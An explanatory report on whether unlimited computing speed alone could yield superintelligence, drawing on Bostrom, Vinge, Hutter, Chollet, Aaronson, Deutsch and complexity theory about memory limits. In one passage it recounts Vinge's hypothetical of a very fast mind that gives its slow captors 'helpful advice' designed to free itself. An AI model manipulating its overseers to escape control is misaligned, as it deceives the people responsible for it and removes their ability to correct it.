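# Whether unlimited computing speed alone could produce superintelligence

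## The question and the resources it separates

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary now in use. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, similarly defined it as an intellect far cleverer than the ablest people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it excels in only one domain.

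Speed is the most obvious advantage a machine has over a brain. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the kinds of superintelligence, puts electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons. This report asks whether speed alone could produce superintelligence. Throughout, "speed alone" means that a computer can run as many steps per second as anyone wishes, but its memory, data, design and everything else about it stay the same.

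### Three forms of superintelligence

In chapter 3 of the book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but faster by several factors of ten. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as that brain does) on fast hardware. Bostrom estimates that an emulation running at ten thousand times normal speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

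A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Firms and academic fields are small versions. To show how much growth the definition requires, Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population and no better means of communication. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once.

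A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better. No one has observed one, so Bostrom reasons from animals and from people with narrow deficits. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, but they have no complex language and make no long-term plans. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, though they think normally in most other respects. Bostrom infers that some talents need their own circuitry, not just general processing power. If he is right, this is evidence against speed alone producing superintelligence, because a brain with amusia would presumably still be unable to carry a tune if it ran a thousand times faster.

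*Superintelligence 5* compares the forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Bostrom thinks any of the forms could in time develop the technology to create the others, so they have the same indirect reach, meaning what they could eventually bring about. They differ in what they can do directly. Speed suits long chains of steps that have to come in order, and a collective suits work that divides into parts. Quality would, "in some vague sense", be the most capable form. Someone who believes speed is enough can appeal to indirect reach, since a fast enough mind might invent whatever it lacked.

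### What "unlimited computing power" bundles together

People who talk about unlimited computing power usually mean several things at once, and an everyday example is enough to distinguish them. A courier has forty parcels, each earning a different delivery fee, and a van that can carry 1,000 kilograms. The parcels together weigh more than that, so the courier must choose which ones to take.

- Serial speed is the number of steps, each able to depend on the one before, that a machine performs per second. For the courier it is the pace at which one clerk adds up the weights and fees of a trial load and moves on to the next load.
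- Memory is the number of bits a machine can store and rewrite while it works; complexity theory, the study of how much time and storage problems require, calls it space. The clerk's memory is a notepad and an eraser.
- Parallel capacity is the number of steps a machine can perform at the same moment. Here it is the number of clerks at the table, each with a share of the possible loads.
- Data are the facts that the work starts from, in this case the list of weights and fees. Fast adding does not recover a weight that nobody wrote down.
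- Contact with the world is the chance to find out more, or to act. Someone puts the unlabelled parcel on the scales, or telephones a customer to ask whether Tuesday will do, and the customer answers at the customer's own pace.
- A better algorithm is a better method for the same job.

The last item on the list can make a large difference. Each parcel is either in the van or out of it, so a clerk who tries every selection of forty parcels has about 1.1 trillion to check. A cleverer clerk goes through the parcels one at a time and keeps a table of the highest total fee found so far for each whole number of kilograms up to 1,000. If the weights are in whole kilograms, this takes 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 updates. It also takes a notepad with at least a thousand lines, while trying every selection needs only a few. Speed alone makes the clerk faster and leaves the other items on the list unchanged,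 but one resource can sometimes stand in for another, and much of the argument about speed depends on how far that substitution goes.

### Steps, machines and growth rates

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could follow without using judgement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing reduced the idea to an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state of the machine and the symbol it reads, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Applying a rule once is one step. A run may reach an instruction to stop, or it may go on for ever.

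Turing showed that a single machine of this kind can imitate any other, provided someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape. That is why one computer can run any program. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any algorithm, given enough tape and enough steps. Turing gave the machine as much tape as it could ever need, but a real computer has a fixed amount of memory. Theorems about Turing machines therefore assume unlimited memory, which is one of the resources that speed alone does not provide.

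How much a faster machine helps depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Growth is linear when the steps rise in proportion to *n*, as when a clerk reads down a list of parcels. It is polynomial when they rise as a fixed power of *n*, as when a clerk compares each parcel with every other (roughly *n*²). It is exponential when each added item multiplies the steps, as when a clerk checks every possible load and one more parcel doubles the number of loads.

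| Items (*n*) | Linear: *n* steps | Polynomial: *n*² steps | Exponential: 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 80 | 80 | 6,400 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

If the machine becomes a thousand times faster and the waiting time stays the same, a linear method can handle a thousand times as many items, and an *n*² method about thirty-two times as many. The exponential method can handle only ten more items, since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Ordinary speed-ups therefore help little with exponential problems, which is a large part of why programmers look for better algorithms. Unlimited speed would overcome this difficulty because the machine could run as fast as the problem required,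 including the 1.2 × 10²⁴ steps per second needed to get the eighty-parcel answer within a second.

A person with enough scrap paper and time could carry out the steps of any Turing machine by hand, and so could in principle compute whatever a superintelligence can. In the online discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a participant asked whether quality superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three forms, is then anything more than a radically faster human. Bostrom answers in a note to the chapter that what counts is achievement in practice, with finite memory and in reasonable time. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to operate a Turing machine but would still have no realistic prospect of developing general relativity.

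Unlimited speed removes the shortage of time, so half of that answer no longer applies. To arrive at general relativity, the patient clerk still needs enough paper, and somebody still has to come up with the program, the rules that the clerk follows.

### Unlimited speed and infinite speed

Unlimited speed means that a computer can run at whatever finite number of steps per second a task requires. Any calculation that eventually ends can be finished within a second at some speed, though no single speed is enough for all such calculations. A calculation that never ends will not finish at any finite speed.

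Infinite speed is a much stronger assumption, because it means completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. The usual example is a Zeno machine, which takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third, and so on, completing them all within one second. Someone could find out whether a program ever halts by running it on such a machine and checking the result after one second. Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that some physical theories, taken in isolation, permit infinite computation in finite time, but that modern physics raises severe barriers to it.

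Infinite speed and arbitrarily high finite speed are easy to confuse because arguments about runaway progress often end in an infinity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes a limiting case in which machines pass through infinitely many generations within four years, then immediately adds that the known laws of physics rule it out. A conclusion that requires infinite speed does not carry over to a machine with finite speed, however fast it is.

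### A faster mind, or a fast machine with any program

Even with speed defined, "would unlimited speed be enough?" can mean two things. In the fixed-mind reading, an existing mind runs faster but its way of thinking does not change. In the free-program reading, designers receive a very fast machine and can run any program on it.

The courier's office shows how much they differ. Suppose the clerk has a blind spot and never considers leaving out the heaviest parcel. Speeding up this clerk produces the same poor load sooner. Now suppose the owner instead hires a very fast clerk who will follow any instructions. The owner can tell this clerk to try every load, which would be an absurd order for a slow clerk but is a sensible one here. Someone still has to write the instructions, but they no longer need to be efficient, so methods that people already knew but that took too long to run become usable.

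In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) drew a similar distinction. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and held that strong superhumanity takes more than running a mind of human ability faster, though he found it hard to say precisely what. He contrasted a dog's mind run at very high speed with a dog's mind that is rewired first and then run fast. He also separated speed from intelligence in the other direction, remarking that engineers using hardware weaker than a brain might conceivably build a being equal to a human in everything except speed. Vinge thought this far-fetched as engineering, but the idea is coherent.

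Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which faster computers shorten the time needed to make still faster ones. He calls the two "logically independent of each other" and explicitly assumes that increases in speed with no other relevant change do not count as increases in intelligence. This assumption is in slight tension with another stipulation in the same article, that intelligence is measured wholly by a system's physical outputs and its dispositions to produce them, because speed affects the outputs when a test has a deadline.

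Hutter is more torn. He argues that a speed explosion, meaning a rapid increase in computational resources of every kind and not just in steps per second, "is not necessarily an intelligence explosion". He bases this partly on what happens when an agent, its environment or both run faster, and partly on the observation that humans are more intelligent than dogs, but not because they are faster. Yet he also notes that many AI algorithms are "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. On simple, well-defined search and planning problems, some of them reach the best possible answer in the limit. On realistic learning problems they tend to level off below it, with one theoretical exception, an idealised agent called AIXI. More computation leads to more intelligent decisions only if the decision algorithm uses it well. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary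 between speed and intelligence.

Much of that difficulty comes from mixing the readings. If the mind is held fixed, Chalmers's assumption is reasonable, and a faster copy can be described as the same intellect running at a different speed. An anytime algorithm is closer to the free-program reading, because its designers wrote it so that extra steps would change the answer, not just when it arrives. Real minds probably fall somewhere between the two, since a person does better on a problem with a week to think than with an hour, up to a point.

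People still miss the distinction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines recent mathematical models of AI systems that improve AI systems. Some of these define the growing quantity as computational efficiency, so that total research labour equals the amount of hardware multiplied by the AI's efficiency. Doubling the efficiency then gives twice as much labour from researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and that the harder job of modelling rising intelligence remains undone.

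### What counts as intelligence

The answer also depends on what intelligence is, and there the field has never agreed. Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg gathered some seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Their own proposal, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The formal version gives each agent π a score between 0 and 1:

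Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments get more weight.

This formula ignores how long an agent takes to act. The agent and environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs on each turn. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out resource limits, and they call adding them to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". Running a fixed mind faster therefore doesn't change its score. Designers who are free to choose the program could raise the score a great deal, because a program that searches further before each action can choose better actions. Much of the real world keeps changing while an agent thinks, so a faster mind achieves more of its goals there by meeting more deadlines.

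Legg and Hutter noticed a problem with ignoring time when judging intelligence. Solving a hard problem at once may show experience more than intelligence, while solving it in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. They therefore treat intelligence as the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as possible within the constraints of the problem. In their framework, "quickly" has to mean in few turns. Unlimited speed would let a program check a trillion answers by internal calculation between two turns, but a program that had to try each answer out in the world would still use a trillion turns.

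In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill at a known task proves little about intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors (what it has built in at the start) and its experience into skill at new tasks, given how hard it is to generalise to those tasks from what came before. Two students who reach the same mark, one after five worked examples and the other after five thousand, differ in intelligence by this definition, which takes no account of how fast they write.

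On Chollet's definition, speed alone does not increase intelligence. A sped-up mind still needs its five thousand examples and only gets through them sooner. The free-program reading allows a possible exception, because a program with steps to spare could test many more hypotheses against each example and so might need fewer examples. That improvement would be due to the program, though speed would make it practical.

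Chollet and the Legg–Hutter school also disagree about whether a single absolute scale can measure the intelligence of all possible agents. Chollet rejects such a scale and ties intelligence to a stated range of tasks, in practice human ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this approach may be too narrow. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to resist memorisation and brute force, but they may measure aptitude for one kind of abstraction puzzle instead of general intelligence.

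Some definitions of intelligence also include scarcity. An entry in Legg and Hutter's collection describes intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Taken literally, this has the odd implication that the closer a machine comes to having all the computation it needs, the less one can infer about its intelligence from its success.

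Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so his definition is much closer to Legg and Hutter's view of intelligence than to Chollet's or Wang's. A program that outperformed every human expert by trying every possibility would meet Bostrom's definition but could still do badly on Chollet's measure.

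## Running the same mind faster

If engineers could run the whole brain emulation Bostrom describes at any speed, the emulated person would still think in exactly the same way. This is the purest case of the fixed-mind reading, because only the speed changes.

### A human at a million times normal speed

A mind sped up a million-fold would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds, since a year lasts about 31.6 million seconds. In an eight-hour working day it would do roughly 900 years of thinking, which Bostrom rounds up to a millennium. He considers a speed-up of at least this size physically possible, partly because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals.

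| Speed-up | A year of thought takes | Thought in an eight-hour day | One outside second feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 11 months | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 9 years | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 900 years | 12 days |

To the person on the machine, the outside world seems to slow down by the same factor. Bostrom imagines someone running at ten thousand times normal speed who watches a friend drop a teacup. The watcher has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup lands. Bostrom says the fall would seem to last several hours, but a fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like a little over an hour. He expects such a mind to prefer dealing with digital objects rather than physical ones, and with other fast minds rather than ordinary people.

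It isn't clear that a human mind could use nine centuries a day. Vinge guessed that a fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million-fold speed-up is more than fifty thousand years of its own life. Bostrom is unsure that it could last even a few thousand years, because a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut even with varied work and regular holidays. He also notes that a brain with a fixed number of neurons can hold only so much, so beyond some point it must forget one thing for each new thing it learns. In the eight-hundredth year, the accelerated human therefore couldn't draw on everything learned in the years before. Complexity theory has exact results on what a fixed memory rules out.

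The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, argued that a sped-up Einstein would be superintelligent, and offered him as proof that superintelligence is possible in principle. In his example, an AI that knew the physics Einstein knew in 1904 and thought as he did, but a thousand times faster, would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. These times are about right, since Einstein published the general theory in 1915 and a thousandth of eleven years is four days. After one year, the AI would have had whatever thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

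The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on world government, and that thinking faster would only have led him to those views sooner. Pinker also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster makes almost no difference without knowing which tiny part of the space to search. Aaronson called this a switcheroo, because the thought experiment starts with a mind that already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, then speeds it up.

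Aaronson is right about that, but his answer leaves open what a thousand years of Einstein's thinking would produce. The historical Einstein spent much of his last three decades on a unified field theory that never worked, and a sped-up Einstein might spend some of the thousand years on similar failures. Aaronson then adds an AI von Neumann, an AI Ramanujan and an AI Jane Austen, followed by thousands of sped-up copies of each, all talking to one another, and concludes that they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. That seems plausible, but this scenario adds a great deal of memory and parallel capacity to the speed.

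### The fast dog

Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He judged that within a few years of the readers' time, or a minute or two of the masters', they would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Yet he called this only weak superhumanity, because he doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would produce human insight: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million-fold speed-up, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours.

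Vinge left this as a question. Written out as an argument against the accelerated human, it runs roughly as follows.

- Speeding up a mind changes when it has its thoughts, but not the range of thoughts it can have.
- Some human insights lie outside a dog's range, so a fast dog never reaches them.
- Some possible mind stands to humans as humans stand to dogs, so some insights lie outside the human range too.
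- A superintelligence would have insights of that kind.
- A fast human is therefore not a superintelligence.

Running the same mind faster does not change the range of problems it can eventually solve, which is almost true by definition. However, a fast mind can still meet deadlines that a slow one misses.

The evidence that human insights lie outside a dog's range is good but indirect, since no dog has lived for a thousand years. The world's several hundred million dogs together live a thousand dog-years every minute or two without visible result, but this is weak evidence about one very long life because each dog starts afresh. Training is a better test. Bostrom notes that chimpanzees and dolphins stay far below human performance even after intensive instruction by people, and that neither slowness nor a lack of company fully explains the gap. Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid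 Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that these animals have the same opportunities as a human to observe and learn about a subject, but cannot turn their observations into equally good predictions about which actions will succeed. A mind of higher quality learns more from the same observations. On that account, the fast dog only goes over its observations more often, with the same limited ability to learn from them.

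The central question is whether a mind could surpass ours as ours surpass those of dogs. Bostrom thinks we should take the possibility seriously. He expects the problems beyond us to have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately, and he suspects that philosophy is full of them. He suggests that our most celebrated philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely managing the activity at all. Aaronson later argued from evolution in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. The width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited the size of the human brain, and natural selection never tuned it for algebraic number theory, so it would be odd if it had come anywhere near the physical limit. This is a good argument that better minds are possible, but it doesn't show that they would have insights humans could never reach,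 because they might reach the same insights with much less effort.

Whether a superintelligence must have insights outside the human range depends on the definition. Bostrom's considers only performance, so a mind that did a century of good human work every hour would probably meet it, even if an ordinary person could follow every step. His definition also allows minor exceptions, such as being unable to dance a mazurka. In the later exchange, Aaronson described a mind whose understanding surpasses von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's surpassed the average person's, and he said explicitly that he did not mean just memory or calculation speed. His own accelerated Einstein might fail that test. So the dog argument, if its analogy holds, rules out reaching quality superintelligence by speeding up a fixed human mind, but not reaching superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

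### Speed as a route to quality

A dog can't get past its limits however long it lives, because it can't write down what it learns or design a cleverer dog. Humans write, build instruments and study how minds work. Vinge himself described the gap between humans and other animals as partly one of speed. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans work through "what if" cases in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. If a new way of thinking could produce that gap, a sped-up human might find another way of thinking that produces a similar one.

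Bostrom argues that all forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. On this view, a sped-up human who can't solve a problem directly may still be able to build a mind that can.

This supports speed less than it first appears to, because Bostrom puts present-day humanity in the same class, on the assumption that people will eventually create some form of superintelligence. If they can, an accelerated human could perhaps do it in less calendar time. If designing a better mind is beyond human ability, an accelerated human will fail too, no matter how fast they think.

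A single fast mind designing a new one would also have to do alone what has so far occupied a large research community, and stay sane while doing it. It would need enough memory to store its notes and hold the new mind. Once the new mind is running, the fixed-mind reading no longer applies, because the machine is running a different program. Vinge's rewired dog is a similar case, except that a dog can't rewire itself. Perhaps a human can, but whether each redesign would then speed up the next is a separate question.

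Bostrom discussed faster minds in an early contribution to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to Vinge's essay. He suggested that if writing intelligent software from scratch turned out to be very hard, the first weak superintelligences might be uploads, meaning scanned human brains, run at a faster clock rate. Those uploads would still face the same software problem. They would probably solve it within days or weeks of outside time if it was hard because it required a lot of work, but even a thousand more years might not help if it was hard because no human could form the right concepts.

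### When only part of the world speeds up

Hutter places the mind in an environment, meaning whatever it observes and acts on, and asks what happens when the mind, the environment or both run faster. Suppose a doctor is watching one patient. A new test result arrives every ten minutes, and the doctor needs a minute to think through one possible diagnosis, so the doctor can consider ten diagnoses per result.

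If the doctor, the patient and the laboratory all run a thousand times faster, the doctor still considers ten diagnoses per test result. The only change is that the consultation ends sooner by an outside clock. Hutter says that without such a clock there is no net effect. If someone ran a whole simulated world faster, its inhabitants couldn't tell unless they could see outside, where everything would appear to slow down. Similarly, if a simulated Einstein and his colleagues were all accelerated equally, the colleagues would find him exactly as clever as before, while people outside would see a century of physics arrive within weeks.

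If only the environment runs faster, the effect is the same as slowing the agent down. With the patient and laboratory ten times faster, the doctor gets ten results instead of one in ten minutes of thought. Decisions become better informed, provided the doctor can keep up. Hutter compares this to speeding up colleagues who answer slowly. But the doctor now has time for only one diagnosis per result, and the illness progresses faster too. Hutter also thinks there must be a limit to how much information an agent with fixed computing resources can use or even search through.

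Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think between observations. This is what speed alone would do in the real world, which would not speed up with the agent. If test results arrive every ten minutes, a doctor who thinks a thousand times faster has ten thousand minutes' worth of thought between them. The doctor could consider forty plausible diagnoses in 2.4 seconds and spend the rest of the ten minutes on rarer diseases, combinations of diseases and possible errors in the test. Hutter expects better decisions from this extra reflection, which he calls a key aspect of intelligence. He also suspects, less confidently, that a fixed amount of information supports only a limited amount of useful thought. If so, the doctor would eventually extract everything the last result can show and have to wait for the next one.

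Whether a speedup counts as a gain in intelligence depends on whose time is used to measure it. Per unit of the environment's time, a faster agent makes more intelligent decisions. From the agent's own point of view, the world has slowed down, so it thinks more about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. The claim that speed leaves intelligence unchanged and the claim that it improves decisions can therefore both be correct about the same machine.

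Research on human expertise suggests how much the extra reflection would help. Sotala cites studies which found that novices typically deliberate carefully over every option, but often still do badly because they don't know which facts matter. Experts have built up mental representations that let them see almost immediately what to do. In one case, a fire lieutenant ordered a crew out of a house because the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. The floor then collapsed into a basement fire that nobody had known about. The lieutenant couldn't explain the order at the time, and at first attributed it to extrasensory perception.

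A novice thinking a thousand times faster than normal would have had what felt like hours in that kitchen, and might have worked out that something was burning below, or might have spent the time on the wrong facts. Novices lack practice with feedback, which extra thinking time supplies only in some fields. Sotala cites a survey of professions in which chess masters and mathematicians count as good performers, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists count as poor ones, and links the difference to the quality of the feedback they get. A mathematician can check a proof as fast as they can think, but a parole officer has to wait years to learn whether a decision was right, however fast they think. The accelerated human should therefore improve most in subjects where they can check their work by thinking.

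### The claim that minds differ only in speed and memory

Some thinkers deny that the dog analogy can ever apply to humans. The best known is the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, who argues in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's main passages and disputes them.

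Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. To claim that they lack something automation could never supply, he says, is to claim that the world is not explicable, and believing in a realm that only superhumans can explain is no better than believing in the supernatural.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch said that brains can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that people can extend both by using whatever technology a faster thinker uses. He also raised the objection that love or mathematical insight might need a specialised piece of brain. He answered that any such piece is a computer connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals, so an artificial device that computed the same signals would do the same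 job.

Deutsch thinks an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, so in his view apes and dogs lack the right program. He therefore agrees with Vinge that running a dog's mind faster would achieve nothing, and they disagree only about whether humans are in a similar position. The artificial device for a missing faculty would help a person who lacked that faculty, but it would do this by adding a computation that the person's brain did not perform before, which is a change of design as well as of speed.

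Patel asked Deutsch whether everyone could come up with the theory of quantum computing, including the more than a fifth of Americans who scored at the lowest level in one adult literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He also cited a correlation of 0.8 between the IQs of identical twins who grew up apart. Deutsch attributed nearly all such differences between people to software, by which he means a person's ideas, interests and culture. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. The twin evidence makes this hard to accept in full, and Deutsch's suggestion that parents respond to some trait nobody has identified explains little. But even if he is right, speed isn't enough, because people without the right ideas or the wish to acquire them may still lack them however fast they think.

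Patel and Deutsch also argued about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door. To Patel, this looked like a conjecture followed by a test, which would be a limited form of creativity. If creativity comes in limited forms, the human form could be limited too. Deutsch replied that genes give animals very sophisticated programs for coping with unfamiliar places. A wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen, but another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances, whereas telling a story about the wolf takes creativity. The question remains open because nobody has a test that distinguishes a very flexible instinct from a small amount of creativity.

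*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what a system can do in theory with how well it performs. All general-purpose computers can run the same programs if they have enough time and memory, yet nobody thinks they are equally capable. Unlimited speed weakens this objection because it removes one practical difference between computers, though differences in memory remain.

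### Running a language model by hand

The universality argument is easiest to assess with a specific program. An essay from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, grants that some people will never pass certain tests, however long they have, but argues that the modest intelligence needed to carry out an AI program with paper and pencil is, in a sense, equal to any other intelligence.

If a language model performs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word, a person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to produce one word and more than three million years to produce a hundred-word reply. To produce a word every second, the person would have to work a trillion times faster. The Foresight essay puts the slowdown for a human-level AI higher, at probably a quadrillion to one.

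Unlimited speed deals with all of that, but the person also needs the model's parameters, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each word, which gives this model 500 billion parameters. Written 500 to a page, on one side only, they fill a billion pages, which make a stack about 100 kilometres high. Copying them out at five seconds each takes about 79,000 years, longer than computing the first two words. Someone must also have already trained the model to produce these parameters.

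The person needs the paper to store the parameters, which take up eight trillion bits at 16 bits each. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, which is eight thousand times too few. He also gives an upper bound of 10¹⁵ bits, which would be enough, but working memory holds only four or five items at a time, and nobody can memorize 500 billion arbitrary numbers. The paper is extra memory, which speed alone does not supply. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book objects that there is "no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity". Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is true, but it adds a resource other than speed.

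Even with enough paper to work on, a person may not understand the calculation they are doing. The philosopher John Searle made this point with his Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. A participant in the Deutsch discussion says much the same about an enormous calculation done with an endless notebook. Understanding a result means forming opinions about it, fitting it into a picture of the world and putting it to new uses, and a person can carry out every step of the calculation without doing any of these. Another participant, recalling kindergarten, says that a child of that age could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic but would have no idea what they were for and couldn't work the rules out again after forgetting them.

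A common reply to Searle is that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese even if the person doesn't. Whether the system understands hardly matters for Bostrom's definition. If the model is superintelligent, then the person and the paper, sped up a trillion-fold, form a superintelligent system. But the person only does the work of a processor. Given the parameters of a poor model, the same person working at the same speed would produce poor answers. The example therefore shows that a human can run a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a human becomes one by running faster.

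Deutsch's defenders in the discussion say that this does not answer his argument, because he never equated explaining with computing. That seems a fair reading, since he argues for universal explanation separately. But if understanding is more than computation, the solid mathematics behind the universality of computation is not enough to show that human understanding is universal, and the claim needs other support.

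### Concepts that may be closed to humans

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its standard form in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and a human may be able to grasp some that a monkey cannot. McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. More speed would not help, because a faster mind would still form concepts in the same ways.

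Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't fit this version. McGinn thought the missing property was an ordinary natural one that a different kind of mind might easily explain. A property that humans can't explain doesn't make the world inexplicable if another mind could explain it. Deutsch could answer that humans could then run that mind's program or connect the relevant part of it to their own brains. Running the program by hand brings back the problem of the Chinese Room. Connecting it might well work, but it would alter the human mind.

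It is hard to say how likely closure is. Nobody can give an example of a concept that humans can't form, and Bostrom remarks that we may be unable even to conceive of some of the tasks that are beyond us. Science provides some evidence for Deutsch's view, since people whose ancestors evolved to hunt and gather have learned to work with quantum theory, largely by inventing notation that reduces how much they have to work out in their heads.

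Another, more ordinary limit can be observed in how people learn categories defined by logical rules, such as "red and square, or else small and not round". Bostrom cites research showing that the difficulty rises with the length of the shortest formula for the rule, and that most people struggle once it contains three or four terms. He suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might see at a glance relationships that humans can only work through step by step. A fast human could work through the steps almost instantly, and so match that mind's answers on any problem where a step-by-step method exists and fits in the available memory. Where nobody has found a method, the fast human has to invent one with the same four or five slots of working memory as everyone else.

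## Speed without more memory

A computer with three bits of memory, and nothing else that changes while it runs, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, from 000 to 111. It is deterministic, meaning that each state determines the next. A program that counts upwards from 000 goes through all eight states and then either stops or starts again. Another program treats the bits as a number *x* from 0 to 7 and replaces it with the remainder when *x*² + 1 is divided by 8. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, 2 and 5, then back to 2, because 5² + 1 = 26 leaves a remainder of 2. After that it alternates between 5 and 2 for ever.

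The same reasoning works for any amount of memory. A machine with *s* bits has at most 2ˢ states, provided those bits include everything that changes, such as the machine's place in its program. Without new input, a machine that runs for 2ˢ steps without halting must have entered some state twice, so it can only repeat itself and will never halt. At 2ˢ steps per second, the machine therefore finishes within one second everything it will ever finish, and running it faster would only produce the same answers sooner.

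For ten bits the limit is 1,024 steps, which an ordinary processor completes in about a millionth of a second. A machine doing a billion steps per second would need 585 years to reach the limit for 64 bits, and about 40 trillion years for 100 bits. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, and the number of states it allows has 2.4 billion digits. Programmers can ignore a limit that large because it matters only when speed is unlimited. The accelerated human of the last section would not start repeating either. On Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁵ bits for a brain, the number of possible states has 300 trillion digits.

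New input, such as a keystroke, a thermometer reading or a coin toss, can push a machine out of its loop. But the machine still has only 2ˢ possible states. If two histories lead to the same state, the machine's later behavior cannot depend on which one happened.

### How much speed still buys

In complexity theory, a problem is solvable in space *s* if some program solves it using at most *s* bits of memory, however long it takes. A machine with unlimited speed and *s* bits of memory can solve exactly these problems. Any such program that halts does so within 2ˢ steps, so a fast enough machine would finish within a second. But no increase in speed would let the machine run a program that needs more than *s* bits.

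Theorists compare fast machines with slower ones by looking at how the steps and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. PSPACE is the class that some program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on steps. Everything in P is also in PSPACE, since a program can fill only a fixed number of new memory cells per step. A PSPACE problem might need exponentially many steps but never more, because a program with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many possible states and would loop forever if it repeated one.

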